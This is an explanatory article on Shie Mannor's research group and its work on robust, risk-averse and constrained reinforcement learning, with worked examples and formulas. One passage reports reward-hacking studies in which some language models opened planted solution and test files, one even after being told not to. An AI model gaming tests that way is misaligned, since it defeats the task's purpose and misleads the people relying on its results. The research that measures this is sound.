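# Shie Mannor's students and their work on robust and safe reinforcement learning

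## Mannor's research group and three meanings of safety in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Shie Mannor, a professor of electrical engineering at the Technion in Haifa, Israel, has worked in the field since the early 2000s, with a lasting interest in what an agent should do when its picture of the world may be wrong. According to the Technion's *Mannor, Shie*, he completed his doctorate there in 2002 under Nahum Shimkin, spent two years at MIT with John Tsitsiklis, held a post at McGill University in Montreal from 2004 to 2010, and has held one at the Technion since 2008.

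His students' later work on safety has three aims: coping with a wrong model, avoiding rare disasters and obeying constraints. Judging by the titles in the Technion's *Publications*, a list of Mannor's papers up to September 2019, he was working on all three before any of the Technion students below arrived. He published on learning under constraints with Tsitsiklis in 2006, on the trade-off between performance and robustness with Huan Xu the same year, and on rare events in 2008.

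### The students

Xu was a student of Mannor's at McGill. In the acknowledgements of the doctoral thesis *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2009), Xu thanks Mannor as advisor for guidance over the previous four years. The dates and thesis titles below for the Technion students come from Mannor's group page, *Shie Mannor*. Its latest entry is from August 2019, when Chen Tessler, Yonathan Efroni and Esther Derman had not yet finished, so it lists a research subject for each of them but no thesis title.

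| Student | Place and years | Thesis or research subject | Later employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huan Xu | McGill, about 2005–2009 | *Robust Decision Making and Its Applications in Machine Learning* | Shanghai Jiao Tong University |
| Aviv Tamar | Technion, 2011–2015 | *Risk Aware Reinforcement Learning* | Technion |
| Daniel Mankowitz | Technion, 2013–2018 | *On Temporal Abstraction for Dynamic Decision Problems* | Google DeepMind |
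| Gal Dalal | Technion, 2013–2018 | *Large Scale Dynamic Optimization for Power Networks* | NVIDIA |
| Tom Zahavy | Technion, 2015–2019 | *Reinforcement Learning and Deep Representations* | Google DeepMind |
| Chen Tessler | Technion, still a student in 2019 | Theory and practice in deep reinforcement learning | NVIDIA |
| Yonathan Efroni | Technion, still a student in 2019 | Theory of reinforcement learning | Tel Aviv University |
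| Esther Derman | Technion, until about 2023 | Reinforcement learning under parameter uncertainty | Mila, Montreal (postdoc) |

Xu (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists the National University of Singapore, Georgia Tech and Alibaba before moving to Shanghai in July 2024. Efroni worked at Microsoft Research and Meta, according to Efroni's *Short Bio*. Tel Aviv University's *Dr. Yonathan Efroni* dates the doctorate to 2017, which is hard to reconcile with Mannor's page, where Efroni was still listed as a student two years later. Derman went to Mila, a Montreal research institute, as a postdoc in July 2023. GERAD's *Esther Derman* names Erick Delage as one of the postdoc's two directors, and Delage had written with Mannor on uncertain models in 2007 and 2010. Mankowitz and Zahavy both took their first jobs after the doctorate at DeepMind. Zahavy co-wrote Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), *Olympiad-Level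 Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*, which describes a system for proving theorems and is unrelated to safety.

The table gives thesis titles for four of the Technion students. Risk appears only in Tamar's, and robustness appears in none. Mankowitz wrote on temporal abstraction, which means planning with skills that last many steps instead of one action at a time. Zahavy wrote on what neural networks represent internally, and Dalal on electricity grids. Much of these three students' work on safety therefore lies outside their theses. Dalal's grid work is related to safety, though his title doesn't show it. It includes a 2019 paper with Mannor on scheduling power outages under a chance constraint, which caps the probability that something goes wrong. This cap is close in spirit to the limits that later safety papers impose on agents.

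### Two routes and three kinds of caution

The Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model for making decisions in sequence. It consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (how likely each next state is, given the current state and action) and rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random.

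Following a policy produces a stream of rewards. Their sum is the return, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Since chance plays a part, the same policy can give different returns on different runs, and the ordinary goal is to maximize the average, or expected return. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, denote it by $J(\pi, m)$, for a policy $\pi$ and a model $m$ that generates transitions and rewards. If $r_1, r_2, r_3$ and so on are the rewards in the order in which they arrive, then

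$$J(\pi, m) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \cdots\right]$$

and the symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over chance.

Suppose a delivery robot can take one of two routes, without discounting. The safe route always returns 8. The fast route usually returns 10, but with probability 0.05 the robot crashes and the return is −10. The expected return of the fast route is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9.0, which is higher than the safe route's 8. An agent that maximizes expected return will therefore always take the fast route and crash on one trip in twenty.

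Someone might object that the 0.05 is only an estimate. Perhaps it comes from dry weather, and the true figure could be as high as 0.15. A robust MDP deals with this by judging each policy under the worst model in an uncertainty set $\mathfrak{M}$, the set of models that the designer wants to guard against:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{m \in \mathfrak{M}} J(\pi, m)$$

At a crash probability of 0.15, the fast route returns 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7.0, so the safe route is better. The choice of route depends heavily on the size of the set. The two routes have equal returns at a crash probability of 0.10, so a designer whose set went no higher than 0.09 would still send the robot down the fast route.

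Or the crash probability of 0.05 may be right, and the complaint is that averaging hides the crashes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. In the worst 10% of trips on the fast route, half are crashes at −10 and half are ordinary trips at 10, so the average is 0. The safe route still scores 8 and wins easily. Here too the result depends on a number the designer chooses, in this case the fraction. Over the worst half of trips, the fast route also averages 8.

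A regulator might ignore both worries and rule that no more than 3% of trips may end in a crash. The problem is then a constrained MDP, in which the agent maximizes expected reward while keeping one or more expected costs, here the crash rate, below set limits. Always taking the fast route breaks the limit because 5% of those trips end in a crash. The safe route has no crashes, but its expected return is only 8. The best policy takes the fast route 60% of the time, which gives a crash rate of 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and an expected return of 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 8 = 8.6. A policy therefore has to be able to choose at random, because neither route on its own earns 8.6 within the limit.

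A policy can easily meet one of these aims and fail the others. The 60% policy satisfies the regulator, but its worst 10% of trips average only 2.6. A limit on expected cost is also reliable only if the model that predicts the cost is accurate. If the true crash probability is 0.15, the robot crashes on 9% of trips, three times the limit, and earns 7.4, less than if it always played safe.

Caution can also reduce returns. If the 0.05 was right, the robust robot gives up a full point of expected return on every trip. Ni and colleagues argue this objection using a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays out half the time, and the training data contain no pulls of the other. An agent with a heavy enough penalty on uncertainty never tries the unknown arm, however good it is. Ni and colleagues favour a Bayesian approach, in which the agent keeps a range of plausible models and maximizes the average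 return over them. This agent tries the unknown arm for a while and settles on whichever pays better, at a small loss if the unknown arm turns out to be worse. Their argument seems strongest where a bad trial does little harm, and weaker where it can wreck the robot.

### What counts as influence

Many researchers work on robust or constrained reinforcement learning without having met Mannor, so a shared topic is weak evidence of where a student's ideas came from. Supervision, joint papers, and later papers that cite the joint work or reuse its methods are better evidence. Supervision is the weakest of these, because it shows that two people were in contact but not which ideas they shared. A later paper that uses a definition or an algorithm from the joint work, and credits it, is about the strongest evidence available.

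Joint papers don't show who influenced whom. In a statement on authorship, Xu reports having done the research for all the main chapters of the thesis and written the manuscripts, while Mannor "provided advice and comments" and helped with editing. The record supports little more than saying that Xu worked out the results with Mannor, and it hardly supports calling them Mannor's ideas that a student then took elsewhere.

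Some of the later work isn't independent of Mannor either. His profile at NVIDIA's research arm, *Shie Mannor*, lists papers with Tessler up to 2023 and with Dalal up to 2025. Mila's *Esther Derman* lists Derman's publications after the move to Montreal, including one on robustness that Mannor co-authored. These papers show that the collaboration lasted, but not what the students did without him.

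These ideas also have sources outside Mannor's group. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published the standard theory of robust MDPs in 2005, a year before Xu and Mannor's first paper on the subject. In the thesis, Xu treats that theory as already standard and tries to make it less pessimistic. Constrained MDPs are older, and the usual reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A student who uses either framework may have learned it from Mannor, from these other researchers, or from a textbook. Even a paper co-written by one of Mannor's former students can cite other researchers for these ideas. Ni and colleagues, for example, cite a 2013 paper by Wolfram Wiesemann and colleagues when they introduce the robust objective above.

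### Public statements on AI risk

Mannor appears to have said little in public about AI risk or about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. The closest statement is in a project description, Mannor's *Relevant Projects*, which calls handling model uncertainty "key for building resilient agents" and gives energy and transport as the main applications. This is safety in the ordinary engineering sense that a system should keep working when conditions change.

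The students have said somewhat more. Tamar says in *Aviv Tamar* that he hopes to bring robots into homes and hospitals, and asks how they can learn behaviour "in an interpretable and safe manner". A paper by Derman on imitation learning, in which an agent copies human experts, describes aligning AI behaviour with human values as critical to safe deployment. The abstract is on Mila's page. Mankowitz co-wrote "Nash Learning from Human Feedback", a 2024 paper on training language models from human preferences, which is listed in ML Anthology's *Rowland, Mark*.

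Efroni has gone furthest, as last author of *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), which describes aligning autonomous agents with human intent as "a central challenge in modern AI". The paper studies reward hacking, in which an agent passes the checks on a task while defeating its purpose. Earlier studies had people or language models read transcripts to look for it. Roth and colleagues instead plant a shortcut, such as a hidden file containing the answer, and use software to record whether the agent uses it. They tested twelve language models on text games and found an average hacking rate of 17.2%. In further experiments, most models hacked more as the games got harder, and an explicit ban reduced the hacking but did not end it.

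*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), a follow-up, applies the method to 89 coding tasks, with the solutions and tests left in a folder that the agent can open. With no warning, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol opened the planted files in 34.5% of tasks. A general warning against unintended solutions cut this to 15.9%, and an instruction not to access solution or test files cut it to zero. Google's gemini-3.1-pro opened them in 47.7% of tasks without a warning and 59.8% with the general one. It still opened them in 16.3% of tasks when told not to read that folder.

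The figures from runs without a warning are harder to interpret. The note that Roth and colleagues placed in the folder describes the contents but doesn't forbid reading them. In one run, Anthropic's claude-opus-5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them, which is quite different from cheating. Gemini's behaviour under a direct ban is much stronger evidence of cheating. The method could also undercount hacks, because it records only the planted ones.

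Reward hacking is a different problem from the three that the delivery robot illustrates. If the robot found a way to collect the 10 without delivering anything, neither CVaR nor a cap on crashes would reveal the problem, since both rely on the reward being a correct statement of what the designer wants. A robust MDP can allow for errors in the reward, but only those the designer thought to include in the uncertainty set. As for Mannor's influence, he supervised Efroni's doctorate, but he is not an author of either paper, and none of the 19 references in the Terminal Bench paper is to his work.

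## Guarding against a wrong model

The robust objective, $\max_{\pi} \min_{m \in \mathfrak{M}} J(\pi, m)$, describes a game in which the designer picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the worst model for it from the uncertainty set. This game is very hard to solve for an arbitrary set because the adversary's choice in one state can depend on its choices in all the others, so the designer can't work out the worst case one state at a time.

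Rectangularity removes that dependence. In its simplest form, the adversary chooses the next-state probabilities separately for every state $s$ and action $a$, from a set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$. If $v(s)$ is the best return that the agent can guarantee from state $s$ onward, then

$$v(s) = \max_{a} \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{p \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\, v(s') \right]$$

A computer can solve this equation by starting from any guess for $v$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, since each round multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. The only addition to the ordinary MDP recursion is the inner minimum, which is usually a small optimization problem.

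The rectangularity assumption often fits badly. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives two examples. Estimating all the transition probabilities from one dataset produces a joint confidence region, in which a large error in one place leaves less room for error elsewhere. In a model of patients' health, a genetic factor can shift many transitions at once. A rectangular set doesn't capture such links, so it also includes models in which all the transition probabilities take their worst values together.

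*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a set of lecture notes by Grand-Clément (2026), illustrates this drawback with an example of two actions. One leads to a good state with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, where $p$ can be anything from 0 to 1. An agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time, whatever $p$ is. But if the adversary can set each action's probability separately, it can set both to zero, and the agent never reaches the good state.

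### A budget of deviations

Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, reduced this pessimism by limiting the adversary. Each state has a nominal model, which is the designer's best estimate, and a set of alternatives. The adversary may depart from the nominal model at most $D$ times. The problem is an ordinary MDP when $D$ is zero and becomes the rectangular worst case when $D$ is as large as the number of steps.

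Whether the problem can be solved efficiently depends on when the adversary has to choose. Mannor and colleagues proved that if the deviating states are fixed before the run and the agent never learns which they are, even deciding whether some policy guarantees a given return is NP-hard. No efficient method is known for NP-hard problems, and most researchers expect none. The proof recasts vertex cover, a standard hard problem about networks, as a problem of this kind. The result holds even if each state's alternatives form a single line segment. If only the rewards are uncertain, though, the fixed version can be solved efficiently.

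In the easier version, the adversary decides as the run unfolds and the agent sees each deviation after it happens. The budget now counts time steps, so the same state can deviate on several visits. The agent has to keep track of just one extra number, the remaining budget $d$. Let $v_t(s,d)$ be the guaranteed return from step $t$ onward, and let $p^0$ and $r^0$ be the nominal probabilities and rewards. Without discounting,

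$$v_t(s,d) = \max_{a} \min\left\{ \text{keep}_t(a),\ \text{spend}_t(a) \right\}$$

$$\text{keep}_t(a) = r^0(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p^0(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s',d)$$

$$\text{spend}_t(a) = \min_{(p,r) \in \mathcal{U}_s} \left[ r(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, v_{t+1}(s',d-1) \right]$$

For each action, the adversary chooses between keeping the nominal model, which saves its budget, and doing damage now, which leaves one fewer deviation for later. When no deviations remain ($d=0$), it must use the nominal model. The calculation starts at the last step, where no reward is left to earn, and works backward. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the budget.

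How large should the budget be? If deviations strike each step independently, and $\mu$ is the number expected over the whole run, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the actual number stays below

$$\mu + \frac{1}{3}\log\frac{1}{\delta}\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + \frac{18\mu}{\log(1/\delta)}}\right)$$

Suppose there are 100 steps, each with a 2% chance of deviation, and we want 95% confidence. Then $\mu = 2$, $\log(1/0.05)$ is about 3.0, and the bound is 6.6. Deviations come in whole numbers, so guarding against 6 is enough, while the rectangular approach guards against 100. The bound is slightly loose, since an exact binomial calculation gives 5.

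This calculation depends on the deviations being independent. If they instead came 20 in a row in a tenth of all runs, the expected number would still be 2, but a budget of 6 would be too small in every run where they occurred. The framework handles small, constant errors better, because an extension counts a slight drift from the nominal model as only a fraction of one deviation.

Mannor and colleagues tested the method on a simulated shop that holds up to 20 items, buys them at 5 and sells them at 50. Holding stock and turning customers away both cost money. About 10 customers come on an ordinary day, and 20 arrive at once on a rush day. Over 100,000 simulated runs of 100 days, a policy with a budget near the expected number of rushes did about as well as an optimal policy computed using the true probability of a rush. Policies with budgets of 0 and 100 did worse. The test conditions favored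 the method, because the rushes were independent and the uncertainty set contained only the alternative that occurred.

The shop also satisfies the assumption that the agent can see when the model has deviated. Ordinary demand reaches 20 customers on only about 0.3% of days, so the shopkeeper can safely count such a day as a rush. A helicopter pilot can also see a storm. Grand-Clément stresses that this is very different from the usual robust MDP, in which the agent sees only states and actions. A robot that slips once can't tell whether the floor has changed or it was unlucky, so it can't follow the policy that the recursion produces.

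In 2016 Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalized the budget to what they called k-rectangularity. Suppose the agent has seen the true transition probabilities in some of the states. This may narrow down what is possible in the remaining states. An uncertainty set is k-rectangular if, for any group of remaining states, at most $k$ different sets of possibilities can result. An ordinary rectangular set has $k=1$, since seeing the probabilities in one state doesn't narrow down the others. A budget of $D$ deviations has $k=D+1$, because the remaining possibilities depend only on how many deviations are left, from 0 to $D$. The agent adds a label for the current set of possibilities to its state, which makes the problem at most $k$ times larger.

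The generalization still requires the agent to observe the true probabilities as it goes. Grand-Clément adds that some sets are k-rectangular only for a very large $k$, and that it is unclear how to extend the idea to problems without a fixed end, where the agent can return to the same state.

### From tables to neural networks

All these methods store a value for every state, which is impossible for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously. In 2014, Tamar, Mannor and Xu instead used linear function approximation, which estimates a state's value as a weighted sum of its features. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019), Tessler, Efroni and Mannor wrote that it was still unclear how to extend such methods to neural networks and where the uncertainty set should come from.

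In their approach, an adversary disturbs the agent's actions, and the designer only has to choose the size of the disturbance, $\alpha$, instead of specifying a set of models. In one version, the adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$ and plays the worst possible action, which is like a sudden push. In the other, the adversary is always present, and the robot carries out the blend $(1-\alpha)a + \alpha\bar{a}$ of the agent's action $a$ and the adversary's action $\bar{a}$, which is more like a constant force, such as extra weight.

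The takeover version is a robust MDP with a rectangular uncertainty set, so much of the standard theory applies to it. It has a deterministic optimal policy, and Tessler and colleagues proved that an algorithm alternating between agent and adversary converges to the solution. Their proof doesn't cover the blended version, whose best policy may have to be random.

Tessler and colleagues added an adversary network to DDPG, an established algorithm for continuous actions. They tuned the settings on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and used the same settings on other simulated robots. With $\alpha = 0.1$, both versions beat plain DDPG on most tasks, with or without random actions replacing some of the agent's choices. The takeover version did worse than DDPG at balancing an inverted pendulum. They suggest that the settings may not have suited this task, or that a strong adversary made balancing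 impossible to learn.

Robustness may not fully explain the surprising gains without any disturbance. The adversary was probably helping the agent to explore. In the takeover version, the gains disappeared if the adversary didn't act while the agent was gathering data, and this version beat the baseline even with no other source of random exploration. In theory, it shouldn't matter which of the two players gets more training steps, but giving the adversary more made the results worse.

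Mankowitz continued to work on uncertain transitions, without Mannor, in "Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification" (2020). The paper's method trains a neural-network policy against the worst of several perturbed simulators. The idea for its "soft-robust" variant, which averages over the simulators instead, came from a 2018 paper by Derman, Mankowitz, Timothy Mann and Mannor.

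### Robustness as a penalty

The inner minimum makes robust training expensive, and Mannor's group has long looked for ways to replace it with a penalty. Xu, Constantine Caramanis and Mannor found such a link outside reinforcement learning, in papers of 2009 and 2010. Suppose a statistician predicts outputs $b$ from a data matrix $A$ using weights $w$, and each column of $A$ may contain an error of length up to $c$. The worst-case prediction error is

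$$\max_{\Delta} \lVert b - (A+\Delta)w \rVert_2 = \lVert b - Aw \rVert_2 + c \sum_i |w_i|$$

The error in column $i$ can move the predictions by at most $c|w_i|$, and in the worst case the errors in all the columns move the predictions in the same direction. The right-hand side is the Lasso, a popular method that penalizes large weights (here with the error term unsquared). Statisticians who used the Lasso to get simple models were therefore also protecting against errors in the data. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor proved a similar result for support vector machines, which classify data by finding a wide gap between two groups.

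Tessler and colleagues still considered it unclear in 2019 how this link carried over to reinforcement learning. Derman, Matthieu Geist and Mannor gave an answer in "Twice Regularized MDPs" (2021), and the main calculation is short. Let $\pi_s$ be the list of action probabilities in state $s$. If the rewards there can be wrong by a vector of length up to $\epsilon_r$, the expected reward falls by at most

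$$\epsilon_r \lVert \pi_s \rVert_2$$

With four actions, this length is 1 for a policy that always picks the same action and 0.5 for one that picks evenly, so the penalty favours spreading the risk. If the next-state probabilities can be wrong by up to $\epsilon_p$, measured the same way, the loss is at most

$$\gamma\, \epsilon_p \lVert \pi_s \rVert_2 \lVert v \rVert_2$$

where $v$ lists the values of all states. The agent subtracts both penalties and no longer has to search for the worst model. The penalty for transitions contains $v$ because a wrong transition hurts more when there is more value to lose. It can also be too large. If every reward is the same, every state has the same value and no error in the transitions can matter, yet the formula still charges for one. This happens because the simple distance limit also admits "probabilities" that don't add up to 1.

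Many algorithms already reward randomness in the choice of actions, called policy entropy. Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine, who were not in Mannor's group, showed in 2022 that this protects against some errors in the reward. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, whose co-authors include Derman and Mannor, extended their analysis to state entropy, which measures how evenly an agent spreads its time over states. For a policy whose share of time in each state is $d$, the worst-case return over a certain set of rewards is exactly

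$$\mathbb{E}[r] + \lambda\left(\mathcal{H}(d) - \log S\right) - \epsilon$$

Here $\mathbb{E}[r]$ is the ordinary expected return, $\mathcal{H}(d)$ is the state entropy, $S$ is the number of states, $\epsilon$ is the adversary's budget and $\lambda$ is the weight on entropy. A policy that visits all states equally often has entropy $\log S$, so it loses only $\epsilon$. A policy that stays in one state loses a further $\lambda \log S$. When $\lambda$ is near zero, the adversary can lower the reward by at most $\epsilon$ in any state. When $\lambda$ is very large, the limit applies only to the average over states, so the adversary can concentrate the damage in a few. The set also depends on the policy, so this result is weaker than a solution for one set fixed in advance.

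In the experiments, agents learned to cross an empty grid and then faced a large wall. Those trained with state entropy got past it much more often than those trained with policy entropy alone or with neither. The ranking was the same when a simulated arm had to push a puck past a new obstacle. Against small scattered obstacles, policy entropy alone did slightly better. All the state-entropy agents also had some policy entropy to stabilize training, so the tests show the benefit of adding state entropy to policy entropy. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) provide some outside support for policy entropy in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, where they found that policies trained with it coped better with noisy observations in chaotic physical systems.

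State entropy does poorly in three settings that Ashlag and colleagues identify themselves:

- **Uncertain transitions.** They prove only a lower bound on the return, and show that no penalty based solely on the policy and the nominal transitions can give the exact worst case. The argument again uses equal rewards: every model then gives the same return, so the penalty would have to be zero.
- **Rare bad outcomes.** Rewarding entropy can lower CVaR by any amount, because it gives no preference to paths with steady returns.
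- **Few trial runs.** With only four runs per estimate, state entropy had no clear advantage over policy entropy. An agent judged on a single run can score well by always taking the same long detour, which is the opposite of having several routes available.

The shortage of trial runs is the easiest of these to miss, because performance in the original environment stayed almost unchanged. A designer would notice it only by testing with obstacles. Adding runs also reduces the error in the entropy estimate slowly. If the state has ten dimensions, halving that error takes about 1,000 times as many runs, compared with four times as many for the expected return.

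### Averaging instead of fearing the worst

Ni and colleagues, including Derman, tested their Bayesian alternative to the worst case on offline learning, where the agent has a fixed dataset and can't try anything out during training. Most methods for this penalize actions that the data don't cover. Their algorithm, NEUBAY, drops the penalties. Its objective is

$$\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}}\left[J(\pi, m)\right]$$

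where $\mathbb{P}_{\mathcal{D}}$ weighs the models by how plausible they are given the dataset $\mathcal{D}$. In practice, NEUBAY trains 100 neural-network models on the data and picks one at random for each imagined run. The policy has a memory, so it can work out during a run which kind of world it is in and adapt.

Without the penalties, overoptimistic guesses become a problem. An imagined run of $H$ steps ends with a guess at the value of everything that follows, which tends to be far too high in unfamiliar situations. This guess has a weight of $\gamma^H$, which for $\gamma = 0.99$ is 0.95 after 5 steps but 0.08 after 256. NEUBAY therefore continues imagined runs for as long as the 100 models agree reasonably well, often for 64 to 512 steps, whereas most earlier methods stopped within 20. When Ni and colleagues cut the runs off much sooner, the average score on one set of walking and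 running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

NEUBAY's overall results are respectable, but they don't show that averaging is better in general. The table compares its mean scores with those of the best competing method that Ni and colleagues report for each benchmark. For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison includes only methods that also learn a model.

| Benchmark | Tasks | NEUBAY | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
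| D4RL locomotion | Simulated walking and running | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | The same robots, with less varied data | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit | Handling objects with a robotic arm | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze | Steering a four-legged robot through mazes | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY had the best mean score on 7 of the 33 datasets, though only 3 of those gains were statistically significant. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 low-quality datasets, and on 5 of the 7 that were of medium quality and covered a fair range of situations. On medium-quality datasets with narrow coverage, it was among the best on only 3 of 15. This makes sense because low-quality data leave better actions to discover, but the models have little basis for judging those actions when the data are narrow.

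Adding a penalty for uncertainty back into NEUBAY had mixed results. A small penalty barely changed the average score on D4RL locomotion, and a heavy one cut it to 57.4. On one Hopper dataset, however, the right penalty raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. In AntMaze every penalty lowered the score, so a lack of pessimism wasn't the problem there. Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by checking performance in the real environment, which is common practice for these benchmarks but isn't possible when trying out a policy is dangerous.

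Averaging looks preferable when the data are poor or reasonably varied and the agent can adapt after deployment. The case for caution is stronger when the data are narrow, and Ni and colleagues themselves suggest restoring the penalties in safety-critical uses. The benchmark scores measure only average returns, so they can't show which approach is better for such uses.

NEUBAY also has precedents in Mannor's work. The 2018 soft-robust paper had already averaged over models, and Mannor and Tamar co-wrote a 2015 survey of Bayesian reinforcement learning. Ni and colleagues cite both, but they credit Dibya Ghosh and colleagues with introducing the Bayesian approach to offline learning in 2022.

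## Avoiding rare but very bad outcomes

Even if the delivery robot has a perfect model, its fast route ends in a crash on one trip in twenty. More data wouldn't make the route safer, because the crashes happen by chance. In *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012) call this inherent uncertainty, as opposed to the parametric uncertainty that robust MDPs guard against. An agent that takes inherent uncertainty into account has to consider the spread of returns as well as the mean.

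### Variance

The most common measure of spread is the variance. If $R$ is the return, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - (\mathbb{E}[R])^2$$

This is 19 for the fast route and 0 for the safe one. A designer can maximize the mean while capping the variance, or maximize the Sharpe ratio, a standard measure of investment performance that divides the mean by the square root of the variance.

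Penalizing variance discourages unusually high returns as much as unusually low ones. Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2011), in *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes*, point out that an agent with unexpectedly large early rewards may therefore seek losses later. In one example, the first step gives a random reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. It can bring the variance to zero only by choosing 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1, so it gives up a reward of 1 whenever the first reward is 1. The agent also has to remember its first reward, since the state at the second step is the same either way.

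Mannor and Tsitsiklis proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any policy achieves a given mean return without exceeding a given variance, even when the model is fully known. Their proof uses the standard hard problem of deciding whether a list of whole numbers can be split into two groups with equal sums. They build an MDP in which half of all runs end immediately with a return of 0. In the other half, the agent passes through one state per number and chooses whether to win or lose that amount. The variance is zero only if the wins and losses cancel, so a zero-variance policy would give an equal split.

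They also give exact algorithms whose running time grows with the size of the numbers, so problems with small whole-number rewards are still manageable. But if the policy depends only on the state and the time, the problem stays NP-hard even with small numbers. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) still describes the problem as lacking an efficient method.

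Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor got around the hardness result by settling for a local optimum. They used a policy gradient method, which improves a policy by small steps in the direction that raises its estimated objective. If $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, $P_\theta$ for the probability of a run and $J$ for the mean return, the gradient of the variance is

$$\nabla \mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R^2\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\text{run})\right] - 2J\,\nabla J$$

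A single run can't give an unbiased estimate of the product $J\,\nabla J$, for the same reason that one throw of a die can't be used to estimate its variance. The algorithm therefore keeps running estimates of the mean and the variance, and changes the policy slowly enough for those estimates to stay up to date.

Tamar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated portfolio with a safe asset and a riskier one that can default and that the investor can't sell for a set period. The policy that maximized the mean return earned more than the one that maximized it under a variance cap, but it took more risk. The policy that maximized the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the riskier asset, and they suggested that other measures of risk might be more prudent.

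### Learning from the worst runs

CVaR looks only at bad outcomes. Let $q_\alpha$ be the $\alpha$-quantile, the return that marks off the worst fraction $\alpha$ of runs. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q_\alpha\right] = \max_{\eta} \left\{ \eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(\eta - R,\, 0)\right] \right\}$$

The first expression requires returns to have a continuous distribution, while the second works for any distribution. For the fast route with $\alpha = 0.1$, the best choice is $\eta = 10$, which gives 10 − 10 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.

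The ordinary MDP recursion works because the best action in a state doesn't depend on how the agent got there, but with CVaR it can. Suppose an agent earns 0 or 20 with equal chance, then chooses between a sure 4 and a coin toss for 0 or 10, and must maximize its average over the worst half of outcomes. For the second step alone, the sure 4 is better because the worst half of the coin toss is 0. Over the whole run, the coin toss is better because the worst half consists of the runs that began with 0, where the coin toss averages 5.

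Applying CVaR again at every step gives a recursion, but an agent following it would choose the sure 4, so this solves a different, more cautious problem. Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott showed in 2011 that an agent can act optimally for the original problem if it also keeps track of the reward earned so far.

Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, avoided recursion altogether. Their reason for leaving variance behind was that it underestimates rare catastrophes. Their method plays $N$ runs, sorts them by return, takes the return at position $\alpha N$ from the bottom as an estimate $\hat{q}$ of the quantile, and computes

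$$\nabla \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx \frac{1}{\alpha N} \sum_{i:\, R_i \le \hat{q}} (R_i - \hat{q})\, \nabla \log P_\theta(\text{run } i)$$

With 1,000 runs and $\alpha = 0.05$, the sum covers the 50 worst, and the best of those has a weight of zero. The other 950 are used only to identify the worst runs. No weight is ever positive, so the update discourages what happened in bad runs but never directly encourages what happened in good ones. Subtracting $\hat{q}$ is essential because leaving it out can make the error arbitrarily large, whereas ordinary policy gradients work with any constant in its place.

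The test was a version of Tetris that gave 1 point for clearing a single line and 16 for clearing four at once. Compared with an ordinary policy gradient, the CVaR method scored lower on average but higher in its worst 5% of games. Its policy avoided deep gaps in the stack, which can earn many points but bring the game closer to its end. The policy's moves depended only on the current board and not on the score so far, so it may not have reached the best possible CVaR.

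Discarding runs turned out to be a serious weakness. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022), which Mannor co-authored, illustrates this with a maze. Reaching the goal earns 16 points, and each step deducts one point, up to a total of 32. A guard blocks the short route 20% of the time, and an agent that meets it loses 32 points on average. The long route is best for CVaR, but the worst 5% of early runs either met the guard or never reached the goal, so the method never learns from a run that took the long route successfully.

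Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success". It follows from the formula because, if more than a fraction $\alpha$ of runs tie for the worst return, $R_i = \hat{q}$ for every run in the sum and the gradient is zero. In the maze, as many as 90% of runs tied for the worst return. They calculate that if a quarter of runs tie, an agent training at the 5% level with 400 runs per step has less than a one in ten million chance of escaping the zero gradient within a million steps.

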